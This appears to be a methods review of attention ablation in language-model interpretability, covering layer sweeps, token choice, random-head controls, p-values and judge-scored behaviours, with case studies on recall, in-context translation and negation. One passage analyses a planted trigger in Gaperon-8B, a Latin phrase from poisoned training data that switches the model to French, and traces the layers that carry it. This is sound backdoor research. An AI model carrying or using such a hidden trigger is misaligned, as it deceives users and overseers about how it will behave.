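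Yan checked the boundary with activation patching, copying the residual stream at the last token from one addition problem into another. Copying at layer 16 or earlier never made the model give the first problem's answer, while copying at layer 17 or later always did. Parts of Yan's text put the boundary at layer 16, but in both sets of figures, layer 17 is the last one whose attention matters.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested the same model on sums of three numbers. They first prevented tokens from using one another's content in the early layers, then extended this ablation to later layers. Performance stayed high with the first 15 layers ablated and collapsed with 16. Keeping the first 15 layers ablated, they then let only the last token read the others, and removed this access working backward from the final layer. With access in only two layers, the model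 still correctly answered 99.5 per cent of the problems that the intact model got right. These are layers 15 and 16 in the paper, which counts from zero, and layers 16 and 17 in Yan's numbering. The two studies used different ablations and different sums, so their agreement on the last necessary layer is good evidence that the boundary is real.

The forward half of that experiment depended heavily on the method of ablation. Mamidanna and colleagues found that performance collapsed when each token attended only to itself for many consecutive layers, most likely because this gave later layers unfamiliar vectors. They instead used a form of mean ablation, which replaced each token's vector with its average over sums that had the same token in the same position but different numbers elsewhere. With the cruder method, they might have concluded that the model needs attention in its early layers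 to move the numbers between tokens.

Another reason to mute cumulatively is to compare the results with the logit lens, which reads a prediction directly from an intermediate layer and so amounts to zeroing all the layers after it. Zhou and colleagues muted every layer after a given one for this reason in their work on negation. They accept that using a window instead might have recovered more of the model's accuracy.

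The layer at which a backward sweep starts to do damage marks the end of a transfer of information, but is easily mistaken for the place where the model computes something. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose training data contained a planted trigger, in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. When a particular nine-token Latin phrase follows English text, the model continues in French. They blocked attention to the trigger tokens in various sets of layers (numbered 0 to 31) and measured how strongly the model preferred French words to English ones at the last token.

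In the forward sweep, Kulumba and colleagues found that blocking from layer 0 onward removed the preference for French. Adding more layers did not bring it back, so this sweep gave no information about layers added after the first step. In the backward sweep, blocking only late layers had no effect. As they extended the block towards earlier layers, the preference weakened gradually until they reached layer 17. They conclude that by this layer attention has written the trigger's information into the residual stream, so the model no longer needs the trigger tokens.

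It would be tempting to announce that Gaperon recognises the trigger in layer 17. Their other experiments point elsewhere:

- Patching the residual stream showed that the trigger's information reaches the last token mainly in layers 3 to 7. Many heads contribute, none of them more than about 3 per cent of the effect.
- The MLP block in the last layer, layer 31, turns this information into a preference for French, and accounts for about 62 per cent of the effect.
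- The attention in layer 17 contributed 22 per cent on average, with large differences between prompts. In preliminary tests, zeroing its output did not weaken the trigger enough to show that the model depends on it, and Kulumba and colleagues say that its role is unclear.

The model does most of the combining of the trigger's tokens before layer 17 and most of the switching to French after it. An attention sweep could not have found the MLP block in layer 31, because MLP blocks don't move information between tokens. The arithmetic results have the same limitation. Llama-3-8B no longer needs attention after layer 17, but Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that it continues the calculation at the last token in later layers.

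### Which tokens to mute

A researcher can mute a layer at every position or only at some, and can choose either the tokens that attend or the tokens they attend to. A poor choice can hide a strong dependence. In the audio-visual model, information from the video and sound reaches the answer through the question tokens. The model's confidence in the answer fell when Suharitdamrong and colleagues stopped the question tokens from attending to the video and sound in the middle layers, and when they stopped the last token from attending to the question in later layers. Stopping the last token from attending to the video and sound had almost no effect in any window of layers, so that test alone could suggest that the model ignored them.

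This route depends on the order of the prompt. When the prompt gave several candidate images or sound clips, then the question, then a reference item to match, information from the candidates and the question collected in the reference item. Tokens in this model can attend only to earlier ones, so a late item is well placed to collect information. A researcher who changes the prompt format has to choose again which token positions to mute.

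Attention weights are a poor guide to which layers and tokens to mute. In the same model, whose layers run from 0 to 35, the last token's attention to the video jumps at layer 31. Blocking that attention in layers 31 to 35 left accuracy unchanged at 42.24 per cent. The jump came from a few video tokens that act as attention sinks.

Tokens that carry no obvious content can also matter. Blocking all the text had cut π0.5's success on the ten long tasks from 93.5 to 39 per cent. When Shi and colleagues repeated the test on parts of the text, blocking only the instruction left success at 86 per cent, while blocking only the beginning-of-text marker and a newline character lowered it to 57.5 per cent. The instruction may still be important, because the prompt tokens in π0.5 can attend in both directions, so the marker and the newline may have absorbed some of its content. But the large drop from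 blocking all the text doesn't measure how much the model uses the instruction's own tokens. Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking attention to the first token severely reduced their models' performance, and they always left that token available.

### Muting while the model reads or writes

A language model writes an answer in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt, and each attention layer stores the keys and values of every prompt token. It then writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token attends to the stored keys and values, so the model does not process the prompt again.

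Muting a layer while the model processes the prompt has a lasting effect. The prompt tokens enter the next layer with altered vectors, so that layer and all later ones store altered keys and values. These remain in place even if the researcher restores normal attention before the answer begins. Muting the layer only while the model generates the answer leaves the stored prompt intact and tests whether the answer depends on new tokens attending to it in that layer. This cannot affect the first token of the answer, because the model predicts that token at the last position of the prompt. It would therefore have no effect on a one-token answer, as in Yan's sums.

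A researcher can also edit the stored keys and values directly, as Kulumba and colleagues did when they set the trigger tokens' keys and values to zero. This differs slightly from attention knockout, which gives the muted token's share of the attention weight to the other tokens. A key of zero gives a score of 0, and since exp(0) = 1, the token still takes a share of the attention weight, but its value of zero adds nothing to the output.

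Muting attention while a model reads the prompt can give very different results from muting it while the model produces its output. OpenVLA succeeded in 70.5 per cent of attempts on average over four sets of tasks. This fell to zero when Shi and colleagues blocked its access to the images while it read the prompt. When they blocked the images only while it produced its actions, it still succeeded in 23.4 per cent of attempts, presumably because the prompt tokens had already taken in some of what the images showed.

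In π0.5, muting more attention sometimes did less damage. When Shi and colleagues stopped the image and text tokens from attending to each other during reading, success on the ten long tasks fell from 93.5 per cent to zero. When they also stopped the action tokens from attending to the text, success rose to 71.5 per cent. This is probably because the first ablation left misleading keys and values at the text tokens and the second stopped the model from using them. On the three other sets of tasks, adding the second ablation lowered success further, by between 1 and 25.5 percentage points. Still, the result on the long tasks shows that muting during reading can break a behaviour by corrupting what the model stores, even when the model could mostly do without the information that the ablation removed.

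## Measuring the change and comparing it with controls

After choosing a method, a set of layers and the tokens to mute, a researcher runs the experiment and gets two scores, one for the intact model and one for the muted model. The difference between them is easy to misread, and a few routine steps guard against this:

1. Fix the behaviour, the prompts and the measure before muting anything.
2. Check that the code ablates what it should.
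3. Choose the layers or heads on one set of prompts, and measure their effect on another.
4. Compare that effect with matched controls, which are ablations of randomly chosen parts of the same number and kind.
5. Report an interval for every result.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited existing code for ablating single heads and found that skipping such steps would have changed the conclusions. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In the main task, the prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. The comparison task was adding two numbers between 1 and 20.

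### A misplaced hook

Researchers usually ablate with a hook, a short function that intercepts a value while the model runs and changes it. In an attention layer, the outputs of the heads sit side by side in one long vector. A learned matrix W, the output projection, then turns this vector into what the layer adds to the residual stream:

Attn(h) = [z₁, z₂, …, z₁₂] W + b

Here zₖ is the output of head k and b is a constant bias. To remove head 3, the hook has to set z₃ to zero before the multiplication by W. The code that Huang audited instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's final output, after W had mixed all the heads together.

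Suppose a layer has two heads, which output 3 and 1, and W writes their sum and difference. The layer adds (4, 2). Without the first head, it would add (1, −1). The misplaced hook zeroes the 4 and leaves (0, 2), but the 2 still depends on both heads.

Across the 144 heads, the effects Huang measured with the misplaced hook barely correlated with the correct ones (r = 0.057, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The top five heads under the misplaced hook included none of the correct five. The same happened in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, with r = 0.001. The error is easy to miss because the misplaced hook still changes the model's scores and produces a ranking of heads.

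Hooking after the projection instead of before it causes little error when a researcher zeroes a whole layer. Zeroing every head before the projection leaves Attn(h) = b, where b is the projection's constant bias, while zeroing the entire output afterwards leaves 0. Llama models have no such bias, so for them the two hooks do the same thing. But the error returns in full if the researcher then reuses the later hook on slices of the output to study individual heads, and the resulting ranking of heads could be meaningless even if the result for the layer was sound.

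Huang's remedy is to run small tests before the experiment. They check that the hook zeroes exactly the requested slice and leaves the rest of the projection's input unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output. For a zeroed layer, the equivalent test checks that h′ equals h at every position.

### Accuracy and log-probability

GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 sums right. Ablation cannot push accuracy below 0 per cent, so by this measure arithmetic would seem not to depend on any head. The model was 99.5 per cent accurate on copying. That accuracy can fall, but only if an ablation changes the output enough to make another word the model's top prediction.

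Huang therefore used log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, measured in nats. Losing 1 nat divides the probability by e, or about 2.72, and losing 0.69 nats halves it. The intact model averaged −0.83 nats on copying, a probability of about 0.44, and −7.44 nats on arithmetic, or about 0.0006. Both scores could fall further. If an ablation halves the probability of the right word from 0.44 to 0.22, log-probability falls by 0.69 nats, but accuracy doesn't change unless another word has a probability above 0.22.

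In an extreme example of a coarse measure, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested a weak intervention on Qwen3-8B by comparing written answers. Of the 2,988 measured changes, 2,975 were exactly zero because the intervention rarely changed which token was most probable. The resulting confidence interval from 0 to 0 reflects only the coarseness of the measure, so it is not precise evidence of no effect.

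Log-probability has the opposite weakness, because it can fall clearly while the model's answers stay the same. Showing that a behaviour has been lost therefore still requires accuracy or some other measure of what the model writes.

### Choosing on one set of prompts and testing on another

The five heads with the largest effects out of 144 probably rank highest partly by luck. The same is probably true of the layer, out of 36, that does the most damage when muted. Measuring them again on the same prompts would not correct for this. Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half before measuring anything, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and tested them on the other.

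On the held-out half, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average (95 per cent interval 0.353 to 0.474), which cuts its probability by about a third. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly identical in the two halves, so chance had little effect here, though it could have a large effect with fewer prompts or a noisier measure. For the same reason, a researcher who chooses the window width or the ablation method by looking at the results needs fresh prompts.

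Huang then compared the five heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which had an average effect of 0.029 nats, and with 1,000 sets of five other heads from the same layers, which averaged 0.051. The comparison gives a Monte Carlo p-value, so called because it rests on random draws:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The p-value is p = (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of control sets and k is the number that did at least as much damage as the chosen set. Adding 1 counts the chosen set as one of the draws, so p can never be zero. None of the 1,000 control sets of either kind did as much damage as the chosen heads, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

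These heads clearly matter for copying, but they might matter just as much for everything else. To check, Huang subtracted the effect on arithmetic from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the chosen heads and averaged 0.011 for random sets, but 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large as the chosen heads did, so p = 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to reporting one larger rerun, with 500 prompts per task. In that rerun, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274, although the effect on copying again exceeded both kinds of control. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads passed this test, with p = 0.001. A single comparison task is weak evidence for either result, and the specificity gap extends the idea to several tasks.

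The positions of the five heads also suggest general damage. Three are in layer 0, one is in layer 1 and one is in layer 11, the last layer. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, identified the same model's induction heads by where they attend in repeated text, and found them in layers 5 to 7, where none of Huang's five heads are. Damage in layer 0 reaches everything the model computes later, and Huang used only zeroing, which also removes each head's constant output. Huang does not claim that the five heads carry out the copying.

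### How many controls to draw

Huang could draw and score 1,000 control sets without running the model again, because each set's score was the average of effects already measured one head at a time. A researcher who ablates several parts together has to run the model again for every control set, and may be tempted to stop at one.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show why comparing with a single random set can mislead. They forced 100 heads of a vision-language model to attend to one of four pictures and measured how far the model's answer followed that picture. Random sets of 100 heads from the same layers scored between −0.34 and +0.84. Two earlier studies had each compared their heads with one random set, whose score could have fallen anywhere in such a range.

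How much random controls vary depends on the intervention and the measure, and the only way to find out is to draw several. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablating five random heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the school-maths score by 6.0 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Ablating the five chosen heads lowered it by about 40 per cent, but an effect of 10 per cent would have been hard to tell from chance. Random sets varied much less when Kadir and Sonntag blocked heads from attending to the image and measured the drop in the probability of the right answer. Their 250 random sets averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of less than 0.01, while their two best sets scored 0.116 and 0.126.

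The number of controls also limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 control sets, it cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads, and the usual correction for multiple tests multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, so no result based on 20 controls could have been significant at the 0.05 level. With 250 controls, their two best sets were just significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.048.

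The right comparison for a chosen set is the spread of individual control sets. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) instead plots the standard error of the controls' mean, over three or sixteen random sets of heads. With sixteen sets, that band is a quarter as wide as their standard deviation, so many of the random sets would fall outside it.

### When the controls do as much damage

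Wang's study offers a warning about controls that are themselves destructive. Wang used the weights of several models to estimate which heads can pass information to one another, and grouped the heads into communities. In each model, one community contained most or all of the five strongest induction heads. Wang tested it on a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of the block, and measured the induction gain:

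G = average loss on the first block − average loss on the copy

The loss is the negative log-probability of the next token. In GPT-2 small it fell from 12.61 nats on the first block to 0.21 on the copy, a gain of 12.40. Wang then mean-ablated the community and, as controls, random sets of heads. Some control sets had the same number of heads as the community in every layer, and others had only the same total number. The table gives the share of the gain that each ablation removed in four of the models. For each kind of control, it gives the median of five sets.

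| Model | Heads in the community | Community | Controls matched by layer | Controls matched by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A figure above 100 per cent means that the model predicted the copy worse than the first block. In GPT-2 small, the community's figure is far above those of the controls. In GPT-Neo, ablating random heads from the same layers was almost as destructive as ablating the community, though the community's figure alone would look like a successful replication. Wang attributes the damage from random heads to the fragility of GPT-Neo's residual stream, where a single dimension holds 43 per cent of the variance, and does not count the model as evidence.

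Even in GPT-2 small, reporting only the median control can obscure a control with a large effect. When Wang ablated 24 of the community's heads, leaving out the induction heads and one head that feeds them, the gain fell by 13.5 per cent. The median fall across the five controls was 5.6 per cent, but one control reduced the gain by 36.1 per cent.

Wang also measured how much each ablation raised the loss on ordinary text. Ablating the whole community raised it by 0.51 nats in GPT-2 small and by 4.8 nats in GPT-2 large. The larger model had lost much more than its ability to copy, so its figure of 108.5 per cent is weak evidence about copying in particular.

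### When no matched control exists

The high figure for Pythia-2.8B's layer-matched controls has a different cause. A layer-matched control takes as many heads from each layer as the chosen set does, so it can avoid sharing heads with that set only if the set includes at most half of each layer's heads. In 17 layers of Pythia-2.8B, the community holds more than half of the 32 heads, so Wang had to fill the gaps with the community's own heads. These made up 222 of the 443 heads in each control, which is why the controls also destroyed most of the gain.

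The size-matched controls avoid the overlap by choosing heads without regard to layer. They removed about three quarters of all the heads outside the community yet destroyed only 2.9 per cent of the gain, which is strong evidence that the number of ablated heads does not explain the damage. But most of these heads came from layers where the community has few, so the controls cannot rule out that the community's layers are more sensitive to ablation.

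In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how models use "marinated" to interpret "lamb" in "marinated lamb". Layer 3 of their smallest model, Pythia-14M, has four heads. They ablated the two that attended most to words like "marinated" and used the other two as the control. Ablating the chosen pair did clearly more damage, but the layer had no heads left to form a second control pair. In Pythia-410M, they matched each of six chosen heads with another head from the same layer. The difference in damage was very small on average, and in the final layers they could not distinguish it from zero by the end of training.

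Muting a whole layer leaves none of its heads to use as controls, since k = n. The researcher can compare the layer with other layers, but a 36-layer model has only 35 others, so p cannot fall below 1/36, or about 0.028. An eight-layer window has 29 possible positions, but up to 14 of the other 28 overlap with the chosen one. Muting layers at different depths also causes different amounts of general damage.

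A researcher can also keep the layers fixed and change which tokens they cannot attend to. Using a grid of four pictures, Kadir and Sonntag blocked sets of heads from attending to the picture that held the answer, then blocked the same heads from attending to another picture of the same size, and compared the results. Both ablations disturb the heads in a similar way, so most of the general damage cancels out in the comparison. Attention knockout allows the same comparison for a whole layer, for example by blocking attention to a name and then to an equally long but irrelevant stretch of the prompt.

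It also helps to test the measure on deliberately crude ablations. Kadir and Sonntag blocked whole layers, and up to 400 random heads, from attending to the image. Their score subtracts the drop on an unrelated picture. These ablations scored at most 0.025, compared with about 0.125 for the best set of chosen heads. If they had scored as high as the chosen heads, the score could not have been used to locate anything.

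### Intervals

Huang's intervals for the chosen heads come from a bootstrap, which resamples the prompts with replacement and recomputes the average effect 2,000 times. The intervals show how much the result depends on the sample of prompts. A report also needs the range of effects across the control sets, which shows how much the result depends on which heads the researcher ablates.

A bootstrap has to resample independent units. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, sampled two answers to each question. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so they resampled whole questions. Ordinary confidence intervals also assume that the researcher did not use the results to decide when to stop. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, developed intervals for intervention experiments that stay valid when the researcher monitors the results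 or shifts the tests towards suspected failures. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for publishing the exact intervention, thresholds, datasets and code so that others can recompute the statistics.

### Behaviours judged in long answers

Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or writing an original story, have no single token that counts as the right answer. They have to be scored over a whole reply, often by another language model. These scores can mislead if muting a layer makes the text incoherent, because the scoring model may then mark the behaviour as absent.

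An invented example with 100 answers per condition shows the difference:

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Layer 10 muted | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| Layer 2 muted | 32 | 8 | 60 |

Muting either layer makes the behaviour much rarer. With layer 10 muted, the model still writes coherent answers, and most of them lack the behaviour. With layer 2 muted, the behaviour still appears in 80 per cent of the coherent answers, so the drop comes from incoherent text. Reporting only the rate among coherent answers would hide the 60 incoherent ones, and the 40 coherent ones may be answers to unusually easy prompts. The report should therefore count coherent answers with the behaviour, coherent answers without it, and incoherent answers, and list refusals separately.

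Judges can also mistake broken text for the behaviour. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) classed an answer as degenerate if it had fewer than three words, if fewer than 20 per cent of its words were distinct, or if it was long and a compression program shrank it to less than a fifth of its length. A safety classifier labelled 73 per cent of the degenerate answers unsafe, although they contained nothing harmful, compared with 16 per cent of the other answers. In one fine-tuned model, 24 per cent of the answers were degenerate, and the measured rate of unsafe answers fell from 19 per cent to 0.5 per cent when these were no longer counted as unsafe.

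Such simple rules complement perplexity, which Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* to check stories written under ablation. Perplexity detects garbled text, but a story that repeats one phrase can pass because it is very predictable. Glazer and colleagues found that ablating a whole MLP block degraded the model too much, so they ablated quarters of blocks instead. When they tested the same ablations on factual questions, they compared them with ablations of 200 random parts and checked that answers had not simply become shorter. Ablating several of the parts linked to creativity raised factual accuracy more than ablating the random parts did. However, of their top ten parts, they show only the ones that beat the controls, which may make the link look more consistent than it is.

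A second judge can score coherence separately, as in *Representational Inertia* (2026), which excludes answers scoring below 50 out of 100 from its rate of misaligned behaviour. A widely used prompt for scoring coherence, printed in full in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), instructs the judge to ignore whether an answer is correct, but reserves the top score for one that "contains no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". If muting a layer makes a model state false facts in fluent prose, this judge may mark the answers as incoherent, and the researcher would then discard the answers that show the effect.

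Razdan and Balamurugan noticed this contradiction in their instructions and rescored 960 answers with a corrected version. They gave the judge only the question and the answer, without the model's name, the intervention or the earlier scores, so it could not favour the expected result. Even then, 872 of the 960 answers received full marks for coherence, so the score could hardly show small differences between conditions.

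*Steering at the Source* (2026) reports evidence of a lost behaviour. Zeroing a few heads in Qwen2.5-7B sharply reduced how strongly the model expressed a personality trait specified in its instructions. Coherence and scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed stable, and zeroing random heads did not reduce the trait.

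## Three studies that muted attention layer by layer

Between 2024 and 2026, three groups muted attention layer by layer in language models to study three behaviours: reciting training text, translating from examples in the prompt, and answering questions that contain the word "not". All three found a clear pattern across the layers, but the patterns support narrower claims than they first appear to.

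### Reciting training text

Language models can repeat parts of their training data word for word, which creates privacy and copyright problems. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, asked whether a model recites text with the same attention layers that it needs for other tasks. They muted a layer by replacing its attention weights with the identity matrix, so that every token attends only to itself:

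aᵢⱼ = 1 if j = i, and 0 otherwise

They chose the identity matrix over zeroing, which they say shifts the input to the MLP block and eventually makes the model write gibberish. But the identity matrix can also produce unfamiliar vectors, because it stops later tokens from attending to the first token. Attention-sink ablation still lets them attend to it.

Menta and colleagues tested two GPT-Neo models (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion). For each family they collected 15,000 training passages, more than 90 per cent of which the models could reproduce. They gave a model the opening of a passage, took the most probable token at each step, and checked whether the next 50 tokens (GPT-Neo) or 32 tokens (Pythia) matched the passage exactly. They measured general ability with three multiple-choice tests (ARC-Easy, PIQA and HellaSwag), a test of predicting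 the last word of a long passage (LAMBADA), and perplexity on Wikipedia text. They muted one layer at a time, then a quarter of the layers at once.

| Attention muted in | Exact recall | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| One early layer | Almost none | Often no better than guessing |
| One layer in the last quarter | Much lower, but less so in larger models | Little change |
| One of the first three quarters | Near zero | Larger losses |
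| The last quarter | Near zero | Smallest losses |

Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation, while earlier layers are crucial for general ability. They found this separation in all six models, but it was weaker in the larger Pythia models, where muting a single late layer reduced recall less.

The results support the claim about general ability better than the claim about memorisation. Recall fell to almost nothing whichever quarter of the layers Menta and colleagues muted, so the last quarter stands out only because muting it largely preserved the benchmark scores.

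Exact recall is also easier to disrupt than a benchmark score. Suppose a muted model still has a 95 per cent chance of getting each token right, and its errors are independent. It then reproduces a 32-token passage 0.95³² ≈ 19 per cent of the time, and a 50-token passage 8 per cent of the time. In PIQA, the model chooses between two answers, and a disturbance of that size may seldom change its choice. Menta and colleagues also counted matching tokens, but position by position, so one extra word early on can make the rest of a nearly correct passage count as wrong.

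Benchmarks can also fail to detect serious damage. Muting the first layer sometimes left scores high even though the model could no longer write a coherent sentence. Muting lowered scores more on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which Menta and colleagues class as tests of language understanding, than on ARC-Easy and PIQA, which they class as tests of reasoning.

They support their account with a mathematical bound. If a is the weight that the last token gives itself, muting one layer changes that token's output vector by at most

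(1 + ‖W‖) · M · (1 − a) + e

Here M is the largest distance between the last token's vector and any other token's vector, W is a linear approximation of the MLP block, and e accounts for the error of that approximation. A second bound shows that the next layer can amplify the change. Both bounds are upper limits, so they are consistent with early muting doing more damage but don't prove that it does. They also don't involve memorised text, so they can't explain why recall in particular should depend on late attention.

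### Later evidence on where recall depends on attention

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, offer an explanation for the late-layer result. They trained image classifiers on the attention weights of three Pythia models and examined which weights the classifiers used. The lower layers were most informative for passages a model could largely guess from their opening, such as repetitive text. For passages it had to recall, the final layers mattered most, especially their attention to the few tokens just before the current one. For text the model had not memorised, the middle layers mattered more. On this account, muting the last layers spares general ability because ordinary prediction relies on them less. The evidence is indirect because they ablated nothing, and a layer's attention weights can differ between two kinds of text without affecting the output.

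Ablations of smaller parts point to early layers instead. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues traced how Pythia models learned 64 memorised passages, then zeroed the few parameters that had contributed most, most of which were in the lower attention and MLP layers. At each model size up to 2.8 billion parameters, removing enough of these parameters stopped the recitation and left prediction of other text largely intact. In models of up to one billion parameters, ablating a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation.

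Dentan and colleagues suggest that these earlier findings reflect guessable text, since 54 per cent of the passages in one such study were computer code. That can't fully explain the conflict, because Eichin and colleagues removed code and repetitive passages and still found early layers important. A simpler explanation is that muting a whole early layer is too crude to detect a head used for recall, because it also removes heads that the model needs for everything else, and recall and general ability fail together.

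*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) removed heads throughout the model. It trained an on–off gate for each head to switch off as many heads as possible without harming prediction of Wikipedia text. In GPT-2 XL, this removed 729 of the 1,200 heads. The number of passages that the model recited for 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Gates trained on LAMBADA removed a partly different set of 558 heads and cut the number of recited passages to 1,133.

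They conclude that recall is spread across the attention heads. The difference between the two sets is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because two sets of that size must share at least 87 heads, and random ones would share about 339. Removing 729 random heads cut recitation even further, to 330 passages, but raised perplexity to 146.82. Recall therefore fails under very different ablations, as it did with Menta and colleagues' quarters. But general damage does not explain all of the loss, because in Pythia-2.8B, removing 396 heads chosen by the gates reduced recitation more than removing 396 random heads did, and slightly lowered perplexity.

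Together, these studies support a limited version of the 2025 result. Word-for-word recall in these models needs late attention, and the benchmarks need it less. Recall may need particular early heads just as much, but the muting experiment couldn't have separated the effects of those heads from the effects of the rest of their layers.

### When a model stops needing the examples

A model can also carry out a task by following examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (2024), Sia, Mueller and Duh gave models five pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate. The prompts labelled the sentences only "Q:" and "A:", so the model had to identify the task from the examples or, in some versions, from an instruction. Without either, it tended to continue in the source language.

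The researchers used attention knockout in a backward sweep. From a chosen layer through the last, they blocked both the new sentence and the translation in progress from attending to the examples, while the earlier layers worked normally. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and repeated each test with five random sets of examples.

The scores followed three phases as the block began later in the model:

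- When it began in an early layer, the model scored close to zero.
- Over a few layers near the middle, the score rose steeply, often by more than 80 per cent of the model's best score.
- After that, the score levelled off, and further access to the examples made little or no difference.

Sia and colleagues call the start of the plateau the "task recognition" point. They argue that by then the vectors at the new sentence already contain the information that the task is translation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the point came at around layer 16 of 32 for translation into French and layer 13 for translation into English. It came at layers 15 to 20 of 30 in BLOOM-3B and at around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. Changing the number of examples in the GPT-Neo and BLOOM models had little effect on the layer at which the point came.

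The models need attention to the sentence being translated for longer than they need the examples, so the plateau does not mark where they stop needing the prompt altogether. When Sia and colleagues also blocked attention to that sentence, the Llama-3.1 models' performance recovered much later and more slowly, often only a few layers before the end. An earlier version of the work, by Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), blocked attention to everything except the translation in progress. In that test, GPT-Neo and an older Llama model never matched their normal scores, even when the block covered only the last layers.

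Two other experiments point to the same region. When Sia and colleagues zeroed the attention output of one layer at a time, the older Llama model did worst around layers 15 to 18, roughly where its score had climbed in the sweep. GPT-Neo did badly around layers 10 to 15. Zeroing also removes the layer's access to the sentence being translated, so the agreement is only rough. They also fine-tuned a small set of added weights in one layer at a time of the Llama-3.1 models, using a few hundred sentence pairs and no instructions. This worked best in layers before the recognition point, which is expected if a signal to translate has to arrive early enough for later layers to act on it.

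Every new token of the translation starts at the first layer, where it can attend to the examples again. A plateau at layer 16 therefore means that each token can get what it needs from the examples in the first 15 layers. It does not mean that the model identifies the task once and remembers it, although the term "task recognition" suggests a single event. The experiment also doesn't show which information the tokens collect. It might be the target language, the format of the answer, or both.

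The final version of the study extended the sweep to writing code. StarCoder2, a family of code models, showed a similar plateau, starting at about layer 19 in the three-billion-parameter model and at layers 20 to 23 in the seven-billion one. A Llama 2 model that was poor at the task improved only gradually. If a sweep finds no recognition point, the reason may therefore be that the model is bad at the task.

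Later backward sweeps showed similar boundaries for other kinds of information, such as the numbers in Llama-3-8B's sums and the Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B. This confirms that models of this size can finish an important transfer near their middle layers. It also makes the boundary look less specific to recognising tasks.

However, the boundary can vary within a model, depending on what information the task requires. Qwen3-8B still needs direct attention to a friend's name in its last layers when it has to repeat the name, and Sia and colleagues' models needed attention to the source sentence until later layers than attention to the examples. One plausible reason is that a short fact such as "translate into French" fits into the vector at each new token, whereas exact wording has to come from the original tokens as the model writes.

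### A gain in accuracy from muting

In the first two studies, researchers looked for layers that a behaviour depends on. Zhou and colleagues also found layers that seem to interfere with it. They wrote pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", where "frog" is right, and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where "dog" is right. Four wordings of each of 162 questions gave 648 pairs. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right word a higher logit (a token's score before conversion to probabilities) than the wrong one.

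Zhou and colleagues tested six models with roughly seven billion parameters each. Accuracy was between 91.8 and 96.5 per cent on the positive prompts, but only between 45.2 and 57.6 per cent on the negated ones. Still, in at least 95 per cent of pairs, changing "indeed" to "not" moved the logits towards the right answer, though often not far enough to give that answer the higher logit.

To find what was suppressing the answers, they applied attention-sink ablation at the last token, from a chosen layer to the end of the model. They tried every starting layer and reported the highest accuracy. For comparison, they applied the logit lens at each layer, which skips both the attention and the MLP blocks in later layers.

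| Model | Layers | Intact accuracy on negated prompts | Best accuracy with late attention muted | First muted layer | Best accuracy with the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 | 53.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 | 61.6% |
| OLMo-2 | 32 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 | 61.6% |
| Gemma-2 | 42 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 28 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 | 59.4% |
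| Qwen3 | 36 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 | 59.6% |

A gain like this can reveal two mechanisms that work against each other. Let D be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog" on the negated prompt, so the model is right when D is positive. Suppose the middle layers add 2 to D because of the word "not", and attention in later layers subtracts 3 because "frog" often appears with "amphibian". D is then −1, and the model answers "frog". Muting the later attention leaves D at 2, and the model answers "dog". Muting adds no information about negation, so the part of the model that still runs must already have contained the information needed for the right answer.

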